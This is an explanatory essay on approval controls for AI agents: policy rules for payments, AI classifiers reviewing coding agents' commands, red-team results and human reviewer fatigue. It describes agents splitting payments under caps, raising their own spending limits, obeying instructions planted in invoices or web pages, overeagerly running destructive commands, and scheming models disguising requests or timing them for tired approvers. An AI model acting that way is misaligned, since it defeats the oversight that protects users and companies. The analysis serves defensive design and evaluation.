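The invoice company's four rules apply to a tool called "pay supplier". Suppose the agent also has a "refund customer" tool, and another rule allows any refund to a listed customer. If the agent can add the pump supplier to the customer list, it can send the $48,000 as a refund. Refusing by default doesn't help, because the refund rule explicitly allows the payment. The remedy is to write a rule that covers the effect, here any transfer out of the company's account, and to enforce it at a point that every tool call must go through. *ActPlane* (2026) does this for files and programs by enforcing rules in the operating system, much as Jing's sandbox did. Progent's easiest installation, which places a separate program between the agent and its outside tools, can't control tools built into the agent.

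An agent can also divide a large action into small ones. Five invoices for $9,600 add up to $48,000, and each is below the limit. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but together they break the daily cap, and a more accurate check of single purchases would make no difference. The policy service needs a running total:

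```
Rule 3: if amount + total_requested(supplier, last 30 days) > limit   -> ASK finance_officer
```

A rule that caps total spending has to count payments still in progress. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up only completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. Dogwood is a version of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. Many policies seem to need such rules, since 28% of the 607 policies that *ActPlane* translated into rules depend on the order of events.

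In AWS's service, a rule's running total can cover at most the past 24 hours, so five payments on five consecutive days would each pass. The total also covers only one session, so a new session starts a new count, as AWS acknowledges, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. The invoice company would do better to keep the 30-day total in its own payment records and send it to the policy service with each request.

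When an agent passes work to a second agent, it also has to divide its budget. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, subtracts the second agent's budget from the first's so they can't spend the same money twice. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving the second agent a negative amount, but the developers fixed this in the next version.

A total can pass the approval check and later grow past the limit. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that refers applicants with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the application proceeds automatically. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check. The insurer can fix this by recalculating the total from the original documents just before it commits to the policy.

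Earlier steps can also change the facts a rule relies on. In another of their examples, an insurance application has four irregularities, and three are enough to require escalation. One step corrects an address, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy as immaterial. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave only one irregularity, so the rule no longer requires escalation. Here too, the remedy is to count irregularities in the original documents instead of the processed version.

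Some payments satisfy every rule and are still wrong. The pump supplier might bill for pumps that never arrived. A fifth rule could check the warehouse's delivery record, but the pumps might also be overpriced or the wrong model. Shi and colleagues exclude a similar problem from Progent's scope, in which an attacker persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. The agent breaks no rule by choosing it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule can give the same answer every time without giving the right one. It recommends testing rules on scenarios that someone else has written, and deliberately altering rules to see whether the tests detect the changes. Catching the errors that remain requires an approver who can judge whether the payment makes sense.

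If the basement floods on a Sunday, the company may want to buy a pump before anyone can reach the finance officer, so it adds an emergency rule with a $100,000 limit. *AESP* lets emergency and everyday policies operate side by side and approves an action if either permits it, so the looser limit keeps applying after the emergency unless someone removes the rule. The emergency rule should therefore expire automatically, cover only certain purchases and take effect only when a named human activates it. In Cedar, a forbid rule overrides every permit rule, including an emergency one, so the company could also forbid anything it would never want to allow, such as paying an account that isn't in the vendor file.

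Standing approvals carry a similar risk because a reviewer approves a type of action once, and later actions of that type skip review. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command or resource and making it revocable. High-risk actions should need regular reconfirmation or not qualify for standing approval.

### Who may change the rules

These rules work only if the agent can't edit them. If it can change the amount in the first line of the pseudocode to $100,000, rule 4 allows the pump payment. The policy service and the payment program then apply the new rules correctly and require no human approval, so the agent alone has decided to pay. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) includes a test of this weakness, in which an agent has to make a payment above its daily limit and has a tool that can raise the limit.

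Taking away the agent's write access is necessary but not enough. Suppose an administrator asks the agent why payments are taking so long. The agent recommends a $50,000 limit, and the administrator enters it without checking what else it would let through. The log records the administrator as making the change, but the agent has in effect chosen its own limit. The recommendation might be sensible, or it might come from an instruction planted in an invoice the agent read.

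This will probably become more common as models write more of the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that converts plain-language instructions into Cedar. For *ActPlane*, an AI coding agent translated written policies into rules for $0.028 each, versus about $11 for a software engineer. At that price difference, few companies will keep writing rules by hand. A model can safely draft a rule if someone independent reads the draft before it takes effect.

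Changing a rule should itself count as a consequential action. One party proposes the exact new text, and a different person approves it without relying on the agent's explanation. A bound approval then covers only that text. The same protection should extend to the records the rules depend on, such as the vendor file and the list of finance officers, because anyone who can add a name to that list can choose their own approver.

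Some rule changes need more scrutiny than others. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bills, proposes that people with less authority may tighten a limit but not silently loosen it. Progent's solver can automatically tell whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. AWS likewise chose Cedar partly because software can analyze its rules. But tightening can also do harm. A rule that refuses every payment is a narrowing by Progent's definition, and it would leave all the suppliers unpaid.

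Running totals, which help catch split payments, make rule changes harder to check. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on rules that refer to earlier actions, so a human has to review changes to those rules. In AWS's service, adding or updating such a rule also ends open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. Even a harmless edit can therefore reset the totals, which is another reason to keep them in the company's own records.

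Reviewing rule changes takes time, and the reviewer has to understand the rule language well enough to notice what a new condition would allow. Progent's 6% suggests that few changes need review, but it comes from short benchmark tasks, and the figure may be different for a company's permanent rules. AWS offers a mode that records what a new rule would have decided without enforcing it, so a reviewer can compare its decisions with the old rule's on real payments. The old rule stays in force during the review, so if it was blocking legitimate invoices, it will keep blocking them until the review is done.

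## A second AI model as approver

Fixed rules leave even more to judgment with coding agents, which work by running commands on a computer. A command can do almost anything, and the same command can be harmless or ruinous depending on the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where someone asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A rule banning that role would also stop an administrator who needed it. A second model can compare the role with the request and detect the mismatch.

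People also tend to write overly broad rules for commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run other commands.

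A model can judge requests that no rule covers, but it doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as giving up determinism for expressivity.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for individual and team plans.

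Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misaligned aims. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both.

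Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the shared branches and proposes a command that deletes all the old ones.

Claude Code first checks the command against fixed rules, which can deny it, allow it or send it to the user, much like the invoice company's policy service. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode suspends rules that allow broad sets of commands, such as those for Python.

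If no rule applies, the agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Some files are protected, including those that hold Claude Code's own settings. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including the branch deletion, web requests and changes outside the project. But if Claude Code recognizes that a command would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, it asks the user. In a terminal, it denies the command if the user doesn't react within two minutes.

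The classifier works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err toward blocking. If that first answer is to block the command, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic expects it to block the branch deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

The second stage removes most false denials but adds unsafe approvals, as Anthropic's own tests show.

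| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False denial | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Unsafe approval | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Unsafe approval | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

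### What the classifier reads

The classifier gets the user's messages, CLAUDE.md (a file of standing instructions for the agent) and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't get an action approved by claiming that the user has already agreed to it.

Anthropic also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input because attackers can plant instructions there. If a web page tells the agent to send the company's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to, the classifier sees only the command to send them, which the user didn't ask for. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

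The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic tried including the messages and results, but the classifier then performed worse on overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

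The agent and the classifier aren't completely separate. Anyone who can write to CLAUDE.md can address both. Anthropic's documentation also describes removing tool results from the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now reviews the actions instead.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defenses leave open to agents, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the researchers put the instruction in the user's input. This is partly intentional, since the agent is supposed to do what the user asks. But if a user pastes a supplier's email into a request, auto mode may also treat any instruction planted in the email as the user's own.

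Claude Code can also pass work to helper agents, which treat the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user. Any task would then look authorized, so the classifier checks the task before the helper starts. The classifier also checks the helper's actions during the task and reviews its work at the end, when the classifier can only attach a warning.

### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach and not to try to get around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the user meant. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action so the agent can retry it.

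After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The limit stops a hijacked agent from trying one variation after another until something gets through, but it works best when a user is there to answer. In Anthropic's original design, an unattended session ended at the limit. According to the current documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few mistaken refusals from ruining a long job, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

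A user can overrule many refusals by naming the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes soft denials, which a specific request can clear, from hard denials, which it can't. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough to allow a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is not. Sending code or secrets to an outside party gets a hard denial, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

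Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish code until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces these limits, but Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit. A deny rule is more reliable because it blocks the action before the classifier runs.

### Auto-review and Chrome's critic

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits file changes and blocks network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second Codex agent, instead of the user, decides whether the main agent may act outside the sandbox. OpenAI separated the two roles because the main agent's training pushes it to complete the task, so it may treat the need for approval as just another obstacle.

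Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review sees much of what Anthropic withholds, including the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. This reviewer could check where "job abc123" came from, but it might also read a planted instruction or a misleading explanation from the agent.

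In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that attempted to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

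In Google's agent for the Chrome browser, one model reads web pages and plans what to click or type, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each step based on whether it serves the user's goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic vetoes a step, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent is supposed to pause before purchases and messages. Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

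| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Each proposed browser action |
| What it reads | User's messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | User's goal, metadata about the action |
| Developer and model | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 by default | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 | Google, a model built with Gemini |
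| How the user can overrule it | By naming the exact action, except for hard denials | By approving one exact retry, which the reviewer may still refuse | By taking over the task |
| When the agent has to stop | 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, if a user is present | 3 refusals in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn | The planning model can return control after repeated failures |

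Auto-review's override is close to a bound approval, since it covers one exact action once. However, the reviewer considers the user's approval and still has the final say, unless the user switches modes.

### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, ran a pilot in which it inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to see whether auto mode would block them (Apollo Research, *Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

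Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the set Anthropic did have access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making the changes, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence. Anthropic announced the project as joint work without saying who paid for it.

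Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Anthropic's product with OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each 10 times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Successful attacks without an approver | Successful attacks with an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
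| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But they had hardly ever succeeded without it, so the test is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks and very little evidence that the classifier works. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Many more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and auto-review reduced that number from about 137 to 42.

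Repeating a scenario 10 times also isn't the same as testing 10 scenarios. Even with no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, attacks could succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. The attackers had optimized their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

The results are also out of date. Trajectory Labs used the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison in August. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the GPT-6 Astra that Jing tested, and Claude Code has had many updates.

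In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

An earlier independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a different weakness in auto mode. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers are from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove old build files. The requests vary in how precisely the user names the target, how much the action could affect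 and how risky it is.

The agent made 253 changes while carrying out these requests. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason is that 93 of the 253 changes (36.8%) were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. For example, when the usual command for removing build files was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded their state. Among the 160 changes that the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

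These rates are much worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, but Ji and colleagues don't consider the results contradictory. They chose requests that were hard to judge, and most requests in everyday work are clearer. Their figures show how auto mode performs when the user doesn't state the limits of a task, which is when a user most needs an approver with good judgment.

The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default classifier is now Sonnet 5, so the 70.3% may no longer apply. The gap for file edits remains, because auto mode still allows most edits in the project folder without review. Anthropic allows this because developers can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. That works for ordinary source code, but less well for a file that another program acts on immediately, since restoring the file doesn't undo what the program has done. Auto-review leaves a similar gap because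 it doesn't review edits that the sandbox allows.

A command can also do more than its text suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's system, CAPER, runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of its effects, much as EffectMatch compares actual changes with approved ones. CAPER blocked both commands, and the agent then completed both tasks safely. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

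### When one developer builds both models

The most serious objection to all three systems is that the agent and its approver come from the same developer, so they may not fail independently. With default settings, Claude Code running on Sonnet 5 may even use the same model in both roles. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, makes this criticism of Auto-review and cites code review data in which AI reviewers left fewer comments on work by an agent from the same product. This evidence is only indirect, because fewer comments could also mean fewer trivial ones, and reviewing code is a different task from approving a command.

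The usual reply is that the two models read different material and follow different instructions. This is a good answer for prompt injection, because if a planted instruction never reaches the approver, it matters much less whether the approver would have obeyed it. The protection is weaker in Auto-review, whose reviewer can read tool results. Even in auto mode, a hijacked agent could put misleading text in the command.

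Separate instructions also help with overeagerness, because the approver doesn't have to finish the task, but they don't improve its judgment. If both models take "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, the agent will propose the command and the classifier will allow it. Sonnet 4.6 served as both agent and classifier in AmPermBench, and the results are consistent with this kind of shared error. They don't prove it, because the study didn't compare Sonnet 4.6 with a classifier from another developer, which might have found the same ambiguous requests just as difficult.

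The reply is weakest when the agent's aims are misaligned. Anthropic points out that the classifier can block a harmful action even if the agent hides its reasons, but this works only if the harm is visible in the action. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model (one that strategically hides its intentions), because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. An agent that shares its approver's training might also be better at predicting what the approver will accept.

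Recent versions of Claude Code let users choose the classifier's model, but the example in the documentation is another Claude model. If users switched to it, the agent and its approver would be different models, but Anthropic would still have made both. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, but the company still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

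## The human approver

Anthropic's advice to have humans review high-stakes changes is a little surprising, because the humans in its own study reviewed poorly. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

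The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). It caught 800 that testers had approved and missed only six that testers had refused.

Testers also did worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize.

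### How far the result applies

With this many testers, chance matters little, and the true rate for similar people in the same setting would be between about 12% and 16%. The setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and a developer about to wipe a real customer database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than they otherwise would.

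Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people as they tire. Some of the fall could come from testers who click quickly, if they were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, 5% is only slightly above the roughly 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Most permission prompts are harmless, so testers late in a session may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

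Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. Still, a modest bias could not produce the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic gave no false-denial rate for either approver, so the study doesn't show how many harmless commands each one stopped. Willison accepted the finding about tired users but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The study also does not establish that a finance officer who reviews six payments a day would miss 86% of the bad ones.

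Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In May and June 2026, the company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. However, users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

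### What an approval rate can't reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That makes the approval rate weaker evidence of reflexive clicking, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. A high approval rate doesn't make OpenAI's AI reviewer careless either; it approved 713 of the 720 requests in its example, or 99%.

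Suppose the invoice company has two finance officers, and each receives 1,000 payment requests, of which 10 are fraudulent. One officer reads everything and refuses all 10 frauds, along with 20 legitimate payments that look odd. The other never opens an invoice but refuses 30 payments to suppliers with unfamiliar names, all of them legitimate.

| | Officer who reads the invoices | Officer who doesn't |
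|---|---|---|
| Frauds refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Legitimate payments refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The company can't tell the officers apart by their approval rates. It could wait to discover frauds, but at one fraud per 100 requests, it would need 10,000 requests to collect 100 frauds. If an officer caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 would go through. At $48,000 each, the company would lose more than $4 million before learning that its officer was not looking at the requests.

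Planted tests give the same information at almost no risk. The company mixes 100 fake fraudulent requests in with the real ones, and the payment program discards any that the officer approves. An officer who refuses 14 of them has a true detection rate between about 8% and 22% on frauds of that kind, which is precise enough to act on. Ten tests would be too few, because an officer who caught one could have a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

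Other figures from Anthropic are better evidence of fatigue than the 97%. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. People who do this are no longer asked to approve the actions affected.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search X-rays for weapons or tumors. In a 2005 search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

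When targets are even rarer, people miss them more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training does not remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers have recorded miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

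An approval prompt differs from a visual search because the dangerous command is in plain view. But people may fail at both tasks for the same reason. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom saw a target began to respond faster, and many of their misses were hasty responses. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands may likewise start to respond faster and approve a dangerous one by mistake.

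*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several causes of approver error besides rarity. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related cause is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Approval prompts encourage anchoring because they present an action the agent has already chosen, and the human only has to agree. People also judge by signs that are easy to check, such as fluent writing or code that passes its tests.

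Approvers also lose skill and context. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A finance officer who used to match invoices to purchase orders by hand would know what the pump supplier normally charges. After two years of approving the agent's matches, the officer may no longer know, and a new officer may never have learned.

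Mitchell and colleagues even say that oversight "degrades the overseer". Their evidence is weaker than the evidence on rare targets. Their work is a position paper rather than an experiment, and it relies partly on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and partly on developers' own accounts of boredom. They also address the possible objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep in mind.

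They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may unintentionally reward agents for writing smooth requests rather than making sound ones. A misaligned agent could also exploit the fatigue directly by timing its requests. Based on the figures from Anthropic's study, holding back a dangerous command until after the fiftieth prompt would raise its chance of approval from about 83% to about 95%.

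### Citibank's $894 million mistake

Reviewers can also misunderstand a payment they have looked at. On August 11, 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon wanted to pay the lenders some interest while a few of them exchanged their part of the loan for a new one. *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what happened next.

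In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to make the payment was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The employee would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Flexcube wired money out by default. To override this, staff had to set three fields, labeled front, fund and principal, to the wash account, according to Citibank's manual.

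Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, which adds a third person to a maker-checker system. The maker set only the principal field. The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the final approver, a senior manager, with a note that the principal was set to the wash account. All three believed setting that one field was enough. Citibank then wired the lenders the full principal from its own money, three years before Revlon had to repay it.

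Three people approved the mistaken transfer. Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back, but some of the lenders kept about $500 million. A district court ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. In September 2022, two years after the transfer, the appeals court vacated that judgment and sent the case back to the district court. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

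The checker did review the entry, so it would be unfair to call this rubber-stamping. The reviewers checked a setting but wrongly inferred its effect. A plain statement that $894 million was about to leave the bank would have contradicted what all three believed. Telling staff to be more careful would have helped less, because a careful person with the same misunderstanding would have approved the same entry.

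### Fewer decisions, with the effect in view

Asking people for fewer decisions can improve the ones they make. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and recommend reserving it for actions that need human judgment. They also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.

The research on rare targets gives another reason to do this. Suppose fixed rules clear 900 of the 990 legitimate payments in the earlier example and send the rest to the officer with the 10 frauds. The officer now reviews 100 requests instead of 1,000, and one in 10 is fraudulent instead of one in 100. The officer has more time for each request and more reason to expect fraud. But the officer never sees any fraud that the rules clear by mistake.

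People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 3% of single commands but 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends in terms the user cares about, and it comes before the work starts, when changes are easy to make.

The comparison doesn't isolate attention, though, because a user may reject a plan for using the wrong design or leaving something out, whereas few single commands give anyone a reason to object. Anthropic's study also didn't plant dangerous steps in plans, so the 39% is evidence that people respond to plans, but not that they notice danger in them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but approving a plan protects a user only if the enforcement point then restricts the agent to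 it.

The approver also needs to see what an action does, preferably not as described by the agent. In an attack Willison describes, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the download tool is malicious and sends out the user's data. An approver who reads only the command would struggle to catch this, because it looks like ordinary preparation. A report on a trial run, like the one CAPER gives its AI approver, could show the attempt to send data. Such reports seem likely to help human approvers too, although CAPER's results don't establish this.

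Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's explanations can be wrong and can increase trust in an action that doesn't deserve it. They suggest having the reviewer record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. For example, the finance officer could open the pump supplier's invoice and type in the amount and the last four digits of the account number before seeing the proposed payment. Software would then flag any difference. This makes it hard to approve the payment without opening the invoice, but it takes time, and early evidence suggests that people may prefer systems that require less effort.

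### Planted tests

Many countries already require airports to test their screeners with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below the standard have to take remedial training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether planted tests also make people better at finding real targets. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that either always contained a target or were much more likely to than the ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards whether they had been right. In a later experiment with two possible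 targets, T and O, planted tests raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every test contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's eyes toward shapes that resembled the planted letter but did not lead them to inspect more of the display, which may explain this. If the invoice company planted only payments with altered account numbers, its officer might get better at checking account numbers but no better at noticing inflated prices or pumps that never arrived. The company should therefore test for every kind of fraud it worries about and add new kinds as they appear.

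Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their participants were students looking for simple letters. For now, the evidence for using planted tests to measure an approver is stronger than the evidence for using them to improve one.

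When these tests are mixed in with real payments, each must look like any other request, and only the payment program and the people who run the tests should be able to recognize it. If the marker that identifies a test is faulty, the company could send money to an invented supplier or discard a real payment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. An officer whose bonus depends on the tests may learn to spot tests rather than fraud.

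### Time to think and authority to refuse

The evidence that making people wait prevents hasty approval is poor. Becker and colleagues review several attempts to make searches more thorough. Delaying people's responses did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Filming people while they searched improved their overall detection but left the effect in place. If the "approve" button had a five-second countdown, the finance officer would probably look at something else during it instead of checking the request.

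Letting people take back an answer may work better. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* found that people miss far fewer rare targets if they can correct a response they have just made. A payment program could likewise hold each approved wire for 10 minutes, during which the officer can revoke the approval. This suits payments that cannot be recalled once sent. However, the hold only helps if the officer notices the mistake within those 10 minutes, and Citibank's staff did not discover theirs until the next day.

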